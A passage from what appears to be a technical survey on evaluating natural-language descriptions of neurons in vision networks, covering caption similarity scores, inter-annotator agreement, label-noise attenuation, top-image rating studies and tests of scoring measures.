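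Caption length also affects the score. MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words and the human captions 4.5. Suppose two people each write four words. One word in each caption names the main subject, and these two words have a similarity of 0.8. The other three words in each caption are details that the other person left out, so their best matches are 0.2. Precision and recall are then both (0.8 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.35, and so is F1.

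Now suppose a program writes only the word for the main subject. Its precision is 0.8. Recall falls because the person's three details have only one word to match, say at 0.1 each, which gives (0.8 + 3 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.275. But F1 rises to 0.41. The program scores higher than the second person because it left out the details, even if the second person's details were all correct.

There's evidence that this is a real weakness of the measure. *BERTScore* includes a test on twelve programs from a 2015 photo-captioning competition. People had judged how often each program's captions were at least as good as a human's. Across the twelve programs, recall correlated strongly with these judgments (0.888), while precision, which improves when a program leaves out details, showed almost no correlation (−0.105). F1, which combines the two, reached only 0.322. Twelve programs is a small sample, and the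 captions describe single photographs rather than units, but the gap between recall and precision is very large.

### One person against another, and one person against a consensus

Even without any of these advantages, agreement between two people would be too low to serve as a ceiling. For example, suppose two people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree on 68% of the questions.

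A majority vote of three people is more accurate than any one of them, because a single error gets outvoted. It is right 89.6% of the time. The possible comparisons then come out as follows:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person and another person | 68% |
| One person and the majority of three others | 74% |
| A program that is always right and one person | 80% |
| A program that is always right and the majority of three people | 90% |

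A perfect program agrees with a person 80% of the time, so the 68% agreement between two people can't be a ceiling. In the second row, a program that is right 80% of the time, exactly as often as a person, scores 74% against the majority. A researcher who compared this with the 68% would wrongly conclude that the program is better than a person. To compare them fairly, the researcher has to score a person against the same majority.

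Something similar holds for captions if the similarity measure behaves like a cosine. Suppose all the workers are trying to write the same ideal description of a unit, and each caption has a cosine of r with that ideal. If the captions deviate from it in unrelated ways, two captions have a cosine of r². So if two workers' captions have a similarity of 0.21, the ideal description would score √0.21, or about 0.46, against each of them.

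| Network | Person and person | Estimated score of the ideal description | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

On this estimate, MILAN reaches about three quarters of the possible score on each network, so its results aren't paradoxical. But the estimate is rough, because BERTScore matches texts word by word and doesn't follow the cosine rule exactly, and because the workers may be aiming at different descriptions, such as "brown snakes" and "chains, poles and animals", rather than giving noisy versions of the same one.

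### Fleiss's kappa

Agreement is easier to measure when people mark which images contain a concept, because two yes-or-no answers either match or don't. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a survey of agreement measures in language research, sorts measures by type of task and discusses label imbalance, where one answer is much more common than the other. Labels for concepts in images are usually imbalanced. If only 2% of images contain a sea lion, two people who always answer "no" without looking agree on every image.

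Fleiss's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Suppose n people each judge N images, and let nᵢⱼ be the number of people who gave image i the answer j, where j is yes or no.

- The share of pairs of people who agree on image i is Pᵢ = (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ² − n) / (n(n − 1)).
- The observed agreement P is the average of Pᵢ over all N images.
- The chance agreement is Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of all answers that are j.
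- Kappa is κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

If two of three people say yes and one says no, the first formula gives (4 + 1 − 3) / 6 = 1/3, which is right because only one of the three pairs agrees. Kappa is 1 when everybody always agrees and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.395 among Mechanical Turk workers in a pilot that used ten units and ImageNet classes the researchers considered fairly unambiguous. In the main study, where workers judged descriptions written by programs, kappa was 0.274 for units in ResNet-50 and 0.191 for units in a vision transformer.

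Three of the researchers also marked 150 images for each of the ten pilot units, and their kappa was 0.774. They agreed quite well about the same concepts, so most of the workers' disagreement in the pilot didn't come from the concepts themselves. The researchers may have been more careful, or known more about what counts as, say, a particular breed of dog. They had also designed the study, so they probably shared assumptions about borderline cases that the workers had to settle for themselves.

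Ambiguous or poor descriptions probably also contribute to the lower values in the main study. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to such descriptions and some to poor responses. MAIA, the agent that runs experiments on a unit, sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity" as its description. Annotators can't tell whether a photograph contains "undetermined selectivity", so even careful ones would give different answers.

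### Why rare concepts lower kappa

Kappa also depends on how common the concept is, even when annotators' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people each mislabel 13% of images, independently of each other and of whether the concept is present. They agree on 0.87² + 0.13² = 77.4% of images, however common the concept is.

If half the images contain the concept, each person says yes half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.774 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.55.

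If a tenth of the images contain the concept, each person says yes to 87% of those images and mistakenly to 13% of the rest, or 20.4% of all images. Chance agreement rises to 0.204² + 0.796² = 0.675, and kappa falls to (0.774 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) = 0.30.

| Share of images with the concept | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Share of "yes" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 50% | 0.55 | 13% |
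| 10% | 77% | 68% | 0.30 | 57% |
| 5% | 77% | 72% | 0.19 | 74% |

With the same error rate, concepts in about 16%, 8.5% and 5% of the images would give kappas of about 0.39, 0.27 and 0.19, close to the values for the pilot, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. Rarity could therefore explain the differences, although other combinations of error rate and frequency fit equally well. The vision transformer's kappa of 0.191 doesn't prove that people were more careless with it than with ResNet-50, since its descriptions may just have been of rarer things.

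Rarity can't explain the gap between the workers and the researchers, though, if the concepts were equally common in the images the two groups marked. If 16% of those images contained the concept, the researchers' kappa of 0.774 would correspond to an error rate of about 3.5%, compared with 13% for the workers.

When a concept is rare, the labels contain less information about which images contain it, so a low kappa is more than a statistical quirk. The last column of the table shows that when a concept is in only 5% of the images, about three quarters of the "yes" answers are wrong, even though each person is right 87% of the time.

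### How label noise lowers a correlation

Oikarinen and colleagues score a description by the correlation between the unit's activations and people's labels. Errors in the labels pull this correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. The usual formula is

ρ(observed) = ρ(true) × √R

Here ρ(true) is the correlation with error-free labels, and R is the reliability of the labels, meaning the correlation between two people's independent answers for the same images. For yes-or-no labels from people with equal error rates, R is approximately kappa. The general formula includes a second square root for noise in the other variable, but that factor is 1 here because a network gives the same activation every time it processes the same image.

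With one person's labels and an error rate of 13%, a description whose true correlation is 0.5 would score about 0.37 if the concept is in half of the images, and 0.28 if it is in a tenth of them. So if two descriptions are equally good with perfect labels, the one that names the rarer concept gets a lower score. Noise can therefore change the ranking of methods as well as lower all the scores. A method that writes "animal" has an advantage over one that writes "sea lion", much as "depiction" had an advantage when researchers compared descriptions with captions.

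More labels per image help. If researchers average the answers of m people with independent errors, the reliability becomes

R(m) = mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

The square root of this number is the factor by which noise shrinks the correlation. It is also the highest score that a description could get if its true correlation were 1. For the four kappas from the study, this gives:

| Who marked the images | Kappa | Highest score, one answer per image | Highest score, average of three |
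|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, pilot | 0.395 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Workers, ResNet-50 | 0.274 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Workers, vision transformer | 0.191 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Three of the researchers | 0.774 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

These numbers are illustrations, because Oikarinen and colleagues favoured images where the concept was likely to be present and the unit active, rather than sampling evenly from the probe dataset. Most concepts are much rarer across the whole dataset, and the ceiling would be lower if people labelled all of it.

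The ceiling is much lower for a single ImageNet class, such as sea lions, which has 50 of the 50,000 pictures in the validation set. If one person labeled all 50,000 with an error rate of 13%, there would be about 43 correct "yes" answers and 6,500 false ones, and even a perfect description would score only 0.07. People are unlikely to mistake that many other images for sea lions. But if they still found 87% of the sea lions and wrongly said yes to only 1% of the other images, the ceiling would be just 0.26. For rare concepts, the score depends mostly on how often people wrongly say yes.

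### Which ceilings are defensible

The square-root ceiling rests on two assumptions. The first is that people's errors are unrelated to the unit's activation, both among images that contain the concept and among those that don't. Suppose a unit described as "wolf" responds to both wolves and huskies, and workers mistake huskies for wolves. Their errors then fall on images that activate the unit, so the observed correlation can be higher than the formula predicts, and the description looks better than it is.

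The second assumption is that people make their errors independently. If all three workers mistake the same husky for a wolf, they agree perfectly and kappa goes up. Kappa reflects only the errors that people don't share, so their labels may be less accurate than it suggests.

Errors probably cluster on difficult images. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a model in which each combination of image and concept has its own error rate, and chose the distribution of rates that made the workers' answers most probable. The average rate was 23%, but many rates were close to zero, as expected if most images were easy and a minority were very hard. However, a simpler model with a single error rate did slightly better when they used each model to combine the workers' answers.

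For yes-or-no labels, a ceiling is defensible if researchers measure reliability on the same kind of images they use for the score, measure it separately for rare and common concepts, and account for how many answers they combine. Dividing the observed score by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation, but when reliability is low, the division magnifies random error. Even error-free labels may not allow a correlation of 1, because a unit's activations vary in strength while the labels are only yes or no.

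For captions, agreement between people can provide a human baseline rather than a ceiling. Researchers could score one worker's caption against the other two, score the program's description against the same two, and repeat this for each of the three workers. This would show whether the program's descriptions are closer to people's captions than another person's are. The program could legitimately score higher than the workers, but that wouldn't prove its descriptions are better unless the researchers also corrected for short and generic answers.

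The most convincing estimate of a ceiling comes from cases where the right answer is known. Researchers can score a correct description once with people's labels and once with the correct labels, then compare the scores without assuming anything about how the errors arise. The pilot by Oikarinen and colleagues allowed this comparison because ImageNet supplies the class of every image. With three workers per image and 180 images per unit, they expected the correlation to be off by about 25%, or about 20% if they also used SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present. ImageNet's own labels contain some errors, so the workers may not account for all of that gap.

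## Asking people to rate descriptions against a neuron's top images

Much of the disagreement between human captions is about wording. A rating task avoids this by giving people a description to judge, so someone who would have written "antique cars" can approve "carriages and old cars".

### Yes or no, with human phrases for comparison

Bau and colleagues tested Network Dissection on AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs. Mechanical Turk workers voted yes or no on whether a word or short phrase described most of a unit's 15 highlighted image patches.

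*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) also tests human descriptions, as a baseline for the approval rate of Network Dissection's labels. The human phrases came from an earlier study in which three people each wrote a short phrase for every unit and stated how confident they were. The researchers took the most common phrase where people agreed and the most confident one where they didn't. Raters then checked whether each phrase was valid, and the study kept only the units whose phrase passed. Finally, the researchers mixed the human phrases at random with Network Dissection's labels, and raters voted without knowing which were which.

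| Layer of AlexNet | Units kept | Approval of human phrases | Approval of Network Dissection's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The second vote on the human phrases is the best feature of the study. All of these phrases had already passed a check, so without a new vote they would have scored 100% by construction. In the new vote, they averaged 83% and Network Dissection's labels averaged 58%, weighted by the number of units. On the fifth layer, Network Dissection's 71% is 20 points below the human phrases' 91%, which is a fairer benchmark than 100%.

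The comparison still favours people. Each human phrase was chosen as the best of three, and the study dropped 494 of the 1,376 units because the human phrase failed. Many of those units may have no role that a short phrase could describe, but the study also didn't count any good labels that Network Dissection found for the dropped units.

Network Dissection did worst on the first layer, where colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 units. Bau and colleagues explain that the colours and textures in Broden match only a minority of these units well. In the fifth layer, 114 of the 194 units respond to objects, which Broden covers better and people find easier to name.

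The task is designed to allow differences in wording. For one unit in the fourth layer, Network Dissection's label is "crosswalk" and the human phrase is "horizontal lines". The two share no words, but raters could approve both if the patches show the stripes of crosswalks. The drawback is that the answers are coarse, because a phrase that fits 8 of the 15 patches should get the same "yes" as one that fits all 15.

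### A five-point scale and a test with random words

Oikarinen and Weng ran two rating studies of CLIP-Dissect. In the smaller one, two evaluators judged 50 random units in each of five layers of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, 500 in total. For each unit, they saw the ten images that activate it most and answered whether the description matched the set. "Yes" (scored 1) meant the description fit most of the images well. "Maybe" (0.5) meant it fit about half of them well, or fit most of them but was too generic or slightly inaccurate. "No" (0) meant it described most of them poorly.

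The evaluators were probably the two authors, since the appendix says "we used" the guidelines. They gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units, without a correction for chance such as Fleiss's kappa. One said "yes" and the other "no" on only 2.4% of units.

Oikarinen and Weng then ran the task on Mechanical Turk to get a more objective measure. They tested 200 random units per layer, or every unit in layers with fewer, and three workers rated each description. Workers again saw ten top images, but now rated their agreement with the description from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The workers lived in the United States, had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, and earned $0.05 per rating.

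| Layer | ResNet-18, two evaluators (0 to 1) | ResNet-50, two evaluators (0 to 1) | ResNet-18, workers (1 to 5) | ResNet-50, workers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Block 1 | 0.635 | 0.670 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| Block 2 | 0.635 | 0.550 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Block 3 | 0.410 | 0.640 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Block 4 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 3.50 |
| Average | 0.636 | 0.674 | 3.60 | 3.53 |

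Both groups gave the earliest layer the highest scores and mostly scored the middle layers lower. The workers' overall average of 3.57, which converts to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, is also close to the evaluators' 0.655. But the workers' averages for each layer vary much less, from 0.58 to 0.73 on that scale, compared with 0.41 to 0.82 for the evaluators. Some of the evaluators' wider spread comes from their smaller samples. The rest suggests that the workers' answers contain more noise, which pulls every average towards the middle.

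A control condition supports this. For ten units per layer, Oikarinen and Weng replaced each description with a random word from CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000. These words should have scored close to 1, but they averaged 2.61.

A random word scores about 2.6, so that is the bottom of the scale in practice. CLIP-Dissect's 3.57 is 40% of the way from there to the best score, compared with 64% when measured from the worst possible score.

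Careless clicking can't fully explain why random words averaged 2.61. If attentive workers always gave random words a 1 and everyone else chose ratings at random, averaging 3, about 80% of the workers would have to be clicking at random to produce that average. Even perfect descriptions would then average only 3.4, and CLIP-Dissect's descriptions scored higher. Many workers who did look at the pictures must therefore have been lenient towards words that didn't fit, or found some connection between the word and the images.

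CLIP-Dissect scores how well each label matches its unit, and Oikarinen and Weng also used the smaller study to set a cutoff for these scores. They chose the lowest cutoff at which the labels above it averaged 0.75 in the evaluators' ratings. By this standard, 69.7% of the units in ResNet-18 and 77.8% of those in ResNet-50 count as interpretable. The labels below the cutoff still averaged 0.53, so the evaluators found many of them at least partly right.

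### Four descriptions side by side

We can't tell from one method's rating of 3.57 whether another would have done better on the same units, so Bai and colleagues had workers rate four descriptions together, one each from Network Dissection, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and their own Describe-and-Dissect.

Each worker saw a unit's ten top images with the four descriptions below them. In the paper's example, the descriptions are "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns". The worker rated each description from 1 to 5 on whether it accurately described most of the images, then chose the one that best matched the set.

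The study covered 200 random units from each of ResNet-50's four blocks and 50 from each block of ResNet-18. Three workers judged each unit, giving 3,000 responses at $0.08 each. Workers had to meet much the same requirements as in the CLIP-Dissect study.

Bai and colleagues dropped a response if the worker chose as best a description that was not one of those the worker had rated highest. This left 1,744 of the 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of the 600 for ResNet-18.

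| Method | ResNet-50, mean rating | ResNet-50, chosen as best | ResNet-18, mean rating | ResNet-18, chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

Describe-and-Dissect leads by about 0.5 or more on both networks and both questions. The standard errors of the ratings are 0.02 to 0.06, so the lead is too large to be due to chance.

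Bai and colleagues average their main results over ResNet-50's four blocks, but they report ratings for each block in two smaller experiments on variants of their method. In one, which tested the step that selects among candidate descriptions, the full method scored 3.54, 4.00, 4.24 and 4.13 from the first block to the fourth. In the other, volunteers rated descriptions without knowing which variant had produced them, and the full method scored 3.77, 3.94, 4.28 and 3.78 after the researchers excluded units that raters found uninterpretable.

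The third block scored highest both times, but when workers rated CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, the same block scored lowest in both networks. A low average for a layer therefore doesn't prove that its units are hard to describe. CLIP-Dissect chose single words, and describing units in the third block may take a phrase.

### Rating each description or choosing the best

The study's rating question scores each description on its own, so all four can score well or badly. The choice question only compares them, so a worker has to pick one even if all four are poor, and a description that is slightly better than the others on every unit could win every time.

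For this reason, being chosen as best more than twice as often doesn't mean a method's descriptions are twice as good. On ResNet-50, workers chose the leading method 51% of the time and CLIP-Dissect 23% of the time, while their ratings differed by 0.48 points. Workers chose Network Dissection and MILAN about 13% of the time each, half the rate expected by chance. This doesn't mean their labels are worse than random words, only that workers usually saw a better description next to them. Methods that write similar descriptions may also split the votes of workers who like both.

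The two questions can also give different results. On ResNet-18, Network Dissection's mean rating is 0.19 higher than MILAN's, a gap of more than two standard errors, but workers chose MILAN's descriptions at least as often. One possible reason is that Network Dissection's labels were more often acceptable without being the best, perhaps because some were safe but uninformative.

Overly general labels can get high ratings because workers are asked whether the description accurately describes most of the images. "Patterned items" accurately describes ten photographs of plaid shirts, so a worker who takes the question literally should strongly agree. A worker who has to choose between "patterned items" and "plaid shirts" has a reason to prefer the second, because it is more specific.

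Some of Describe-and-Dissect's own candidate descriptions are vague. For one unit in the second block of ResNet-50, the first candidate was "Visual Elements", which the selection step replaced with "colorful festive settings". Across the four blocks, selection raised the mean rating only from 3.84 to 3.97. If many of the rejected candidates were as vague as "Visual Elements", the raters didn't penalize them much.

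Forced choice only partly solves the problem of vague descriptions, because it penalizes them only when a more specific description is available and also fits. None of the three studies included a deliberately vague description, such as "photograph", for every unit. This would have been a useful addition to Oikarinen and Weng's random words, which show how raters treat wrong descriptions, because it would show how they treat one that is true but uninformative.

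### What filtering removes

Bai and colleagues' consistency check rejected 27% of the responses, but it probably let a lot of careless ones through. If a worker gives four random ratings and then picks a favourite at random, the favourite has the highest rating, or ties for it, 36% of the time. (If the favourite's rating is k, the other three are no higher with probability (k/5)³, and the average of this over the five ratings is 0.36.)

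If every rejected response came from a worker answering at random, about 42% of all responses would have been random, since the check rejects only 64% of them. Random responses would still make up about a fifth of the data after filtering. The check also accepts anyone who gives all four descriptions the same rating, because any choice is then consistent with the ratings.

This doesn't undermine Describe-and-Dissect's lead. Careless workers' answers shrink the gaps between methods and can't create one, as long as those workers don't favour a particular position on the screen.

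The filter can also reject honest answers. Suppose eight of the ten images show plaid shirts and two show striped curtains. A careful worker might give "patterned items" a 5, because it fits all ten, and "plaid shirts" a 4. Asked for the best match, the same worker might pick "plaid shirts" because it is more informative. Both answers are reasonable, but the filter treats them as a contradiction and removes responses like this, in which a worker rates the broader description higher but prefers the more specific one. The filter also guarantees that answers to the two questions mostly agree in the remaining data, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

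### Who chooses the images

In all three studies, researchers tested their own methods. They took some precautions, such as hiding the origin of the phrases in the Network Dissection study. But researchers make many choices before the rating begins, and one of the most important is which images to show.

Researchers commonly rank images for a convolutional unit by either the mean or the maximum of its activation map. The mean favours images that excite the unit over a large area, while the maximum favours images with a strong response at a single spot. Bai and colleagues showed the images with the highest mean, the ranking that Describe-and-Dissect and CLIP-Dissect also use. They acknowledge that images with the highest maximum would probably have been better for MILAN, and that no choice would be good for all methods.

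They defend their images by saying that their probe dataset, which combines the ImageNet validation set with Broden, includes the image sets of the earlier methods. They are therefore unlikely to have missed a strongly activating image, but this doesn't settle how to rank the images.

The methods also use different criteria to choose labels. CLIP-Dissect chooses a word that fits the 100 most active images, with almost equal weight on each. Describe-and-Dissect prompts its language model for a label that can "represent most, not necessarily all, of the conceptual similarities" between the captions of the top images. Workers then judged whether the label described most of ten top images. Because this question is almost the same as the prompt, Describe-and-Dissect has an advantage in the test even if its descriptions are no better for the rest of the dataset.

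Rating descriptions against new images would reduce this advantage. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, recommend evaluating a description on different images from those used to write it. A program that described a feature that ten photographs shared by chance would lose points if the next ten lacked it.

### Recall and precision

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* argues that top-image ratings capture only half of what makes a description correct. This is the main objection to these ratings, and it would apply even with perfect raters and fresh top images. Two of the paper's three authors created CLIP-Dissect and took part in the Describe-and-Dissect study, so the criticism covers their own earlier work.

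Let A be the set of images that activate a unit, and C the set of images that contain the concept in its description. Then:

- Recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|, the share of the active images that contain the concept.
- Precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|, the share of the images with the concept that activate the unit.

(Some papers swap the two names. Here the description is a prediction of when the unit will fire. If the unit is instead a detector of the concept, recall becomes precision and vice versa.)

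Raters who see only top images can estimate recall, because all of those images are in A, but not precision, which also depends on images that contain the concept and don't activate the unit. In the studies above, people judged the whole set at once, which Oikarinen and colleagues regard as a less precise way of asking whether each image contains the concept.

Take a unit that fires on 100 of 10,000 images. All 100 show ibex, a kind of wild goat, and there are no other ibex in the dataset. Animals of some kind appear in 4,000 images. For the description "animal", recall is 100/100 = 1.0, while precision is 100/4,000 = 0.025. If the unit is simply on or off, the correlation between its activation and the presence of an animal is

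(0.01 − 0.01 × 0.4) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.006 / 0.0487 ≈ 0.12.

The first term in the numerator is the share of images that have both an animal and an active unit, and the second is the share that would have both by chance. The table adds other descriptions, with invented counts. It also adds F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Description | Images with the concept | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correlation |
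|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ibex | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ibex on bare rock | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| horned animal | 400 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| animal | 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| photograph | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | undefined |

Raters shown ten of the ibex images would have to agree that "animal" describes most of them, and that "photograph" does too. "Ibex on bare rock" would be a borderline case if half of the images showed rock, although it predicts the unit's activity far better than "animal" does.

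A sensible rater might not approve "animal" for a neuron whose top ten images all show ibex, since a neuron that responds to animals in general would be unlikely to produce that result. The guidelines for Oikarinen and Weng's two evaluators counted an accurate but too generic description as only a "maybe", so their smaller study measures more than recall.

But a rater would also see ten ibex if the unit responded to all animals and most strongly to ibex. "Animal" would then be a good description and "ibex" a bad one, with a recall of 0.025. The top images are identical in the two cases, so even an expert couldn't tell from them which description is right.

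This second case also shows that ratings measure recall only among the very strongest activations, so a description can fit those and fail on the rest. In the first layer of ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "zebra", though according to Oikarinen and Weng it probably detects stripes. It labelled another "underwater", though that unit probably responds to blue, and the people who captioned it for MILANNOTATIONS made the same mistake.

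For the units with the clearest labels, Oikarinen and Weng also looked at images that produced weaker activations. The descriptions tended to fit the top 0.1% of images quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed rather different things. Descriptions of colours continued to fit better than descriptions of objects. The mismatch is partly due to the dataset. A class such as sea lions makes up exactly 0.1% of the ImageNet validation set, so even a perfect sea lion detector would have other things in the rest of its top 1%.

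### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests that any way of scoring descriptions should pass. They start with a unit, the concept that best describes it, and yes-or-no labels for whether each image contains that concept. They then damage the labels and check whether the score goes down.

- In the Missing Labels test, each "yes" becomes a "no" with probability one half. This imitates a description that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
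- In the Extra Labels test, random images switch from "no" to "yes" until there are about twice as many. This imitates a description that is too generic, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to dogs.

For the ibex unit, the Missing Labels test leaves about 50 of the 100 labels. Recall passes this test because it falls to 0.5. Precision fails because it stays at 1, since all the remaining labels are on active images. The Extra Labels test adds about 100 random images, which lowers precision to 0.5 but leaves recall at 1. Adding labels can never lower recall, so a measure of recall alone always fails this test. Correlation falls to about 0.70 or 0.71 in both tests.

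The researchers ran the tests in eight settings. These included hidden and output units in vision models, units trained to represent chosen concepts, and units in language models. The images came from ImageNet, Places365 and CUB200 (a collection of bird photographs), and the text came from OpenWebText. The researchers also simulated units that match their concept perfectly and fire on anywhere from about half of the inputs to very few.

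For each measure, they counted the units on which the score fell by more than 0.001, after scaling the measure to run from 0 to 1. A measure passed if this happened for more than 90% of units in both tests, with real and simulated units. These are some of the results for real units:

| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict with simulated units included |
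|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
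| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

Only five of the 18 measures passed, and two others were borderline. Network Dissection's automatic score, intersection over union, was one of the five, although the rating study that Bau and colleagues used to validate the method measures something close to recall. INVERT's score is the inverse AUC, which tends to favour concepts that are too specific.

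Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Accuracy is the share of images on which the description and the unit agree. If a unit fires on 10 of 10,000 images and the description matches exactly those 10, doubling the number of images labeled as matching adds 10 errors. Half of the positive labels are then wrong, but accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, because most images neither match the description nor activate the unit.

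The last row of the table shows that adding a few ordinary images may not be enough to repair a rating study. Oikarinen and colleagues calculated the correlation on 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 chosen at random, a mix that researchers often use for language models, and it failed the Extra Labels test. In the ibex example, the 100 extra labels fall on about 1% of the inactive images, so there is about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) that none of the 25 random images has one and the evaluator sees no evidence of the error.

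The researchers present the tests as a minimum requirement, so a measure that passes isn't necessarily good. Cosine similarity passes, for instance, but it's very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Removing or adding labels at random also creates an artificial kind of error, although the results were almost the same when the researchers used real broader categories in place of random extra labels. The tests used labels from datasets, not people's ratings, so the case against rating studies rests on the argument that they are equivalent to measuring recall. That argument is most convincing when raters answer a literal yes-or-no question and less so when they can penalise a description for being generic.

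### Why researchers still use top images

Researchers use this method mainly because it is cheap. The CLIP-Dissect study collected three ratings per unit at $0.05 each, or $0.15 per unit, and Bai and colleagues paid $0.24 per unit to compare four descriptions. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people label every image in the dataset would cost about $600 for a single description, before any savings from sampling. Recall is much cheaper to measure because it depends only on the images that activate the unit, and nearly all images don't.

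Recall is also informative. In a second experiment in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, the researchers scored units with known roles, mostly output units, against their correct descriptions and many incorrect ones. They measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0. Recall got 0.67, well above guessing but clearly below correlation, which did best at 0.88. Recall may do worse on hidden units, and the researchers warn against relying too much on results from output units.

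Supporters of top-image ratings could also argue that the ratings are good enough for units that respond to only one thing. If a unit responds to birds at every level of activation, as neuron 140 in ResNet-50 does, then its top ten images are a fair sample of all the images that activate it, and a description that fits them should fit the rest.

This argument is correct about recall, but it doesn't help with precision. The ibex unit also responds to only one thing, and raters would still approve "animal". A researcher also has to know that a unit responds to only one thing before relying on this argument, and the top images can't establish that. Neuron 136 looks like a pure snow and skiing unit from its top images, but its weaker activations include dogs.

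For units that pass such a check, ratings are most useful when the competing descriptions are about equally specific. Raters can then choose between "ibex" and "sheep", because one of them doesn't match the pictures. Ratings are least useful for comparing a program that writes cautious descriptions with one that writes detailed ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest keeping the human ratings to measure recall and using an image generator to measure precision. A program would generate, for example, 200 pictures of "an animal" and run them through the network. If only five activate the unit, precision is about 0.025, and combining this with a recall of 1 from the raters gives an F1 of about 0.05. Raters don't have to look at thousands of photographs without ibex in them. The result depends on the generator, though. If it mostly draws dogs and cats when asked for an animal, a unit that responds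 to rarer animals, such as ibex, may seem not to respond to animals at all.

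## Asking people which images contain the described concept

People mark images drawn from the whole dataset, not only a unit's top images. Oikarinen and colleagues released the first version of their marking study in June 2025 and the final version, *Beyond Top Activations*, in 2026. The final version has a larger pilot and main study, and several of the most important numbers changed.

### From ticks to a correlation score

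A Mechanical Turk worker sees a description and 15 images, and ticks every image that contains the described concept. The task takes about 15 seconds and pays $0.05. The researchers then compare the ticks with the unit's activations.

Let aᵢ be the unit's activation on image i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Over a dataset of N images, the correlation score is

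ρ = (1/N) × Σᵢ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ꜀) / (σₐσ꜀)

where μₐ and μ꜀ are the averages of the activations and the labels, and σₐ and σ꜀ are their standard deviations. The score is 1 if the activations follow the labels perfectly and 0 if the unit is on average no more active on images with the concept than on other images.

When the labels are all 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

ρ = z × √(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of images that contain the concept, and z is how many standard deviations the unit's average activation on those images lies above its overall average. The rarer the concept, the larger z must be for the same score. If the concept appears in 0.1% of the images, z has to be about 16 for a score of 0.5.

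Only a unit that is nearly inactive on everything else can reach such a value. Neuron 2187 in the vision transformer seems to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats, and its description is one of several in that network that scored above 0.5. The researchers saw no very high scores in ResNet-50, where units are active on more images and often respond to several unrelated things.

The score also penalizes descriptions that leave things out. Consider again the invented unit that is active on 1,000 of 50,000 images, with those 1,000 showing skiing, other snowy scenes and huskies. Suppose the unit is either on or off, and 200 of the dataset's 250 pictures of skiing activate it. The description "skiing" then scores 0.39. If "snow or a husky" fits 1,250 images, including all 1,000 that activate the unit, that description scores 0.89.

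### Why labelling everything doesn't work

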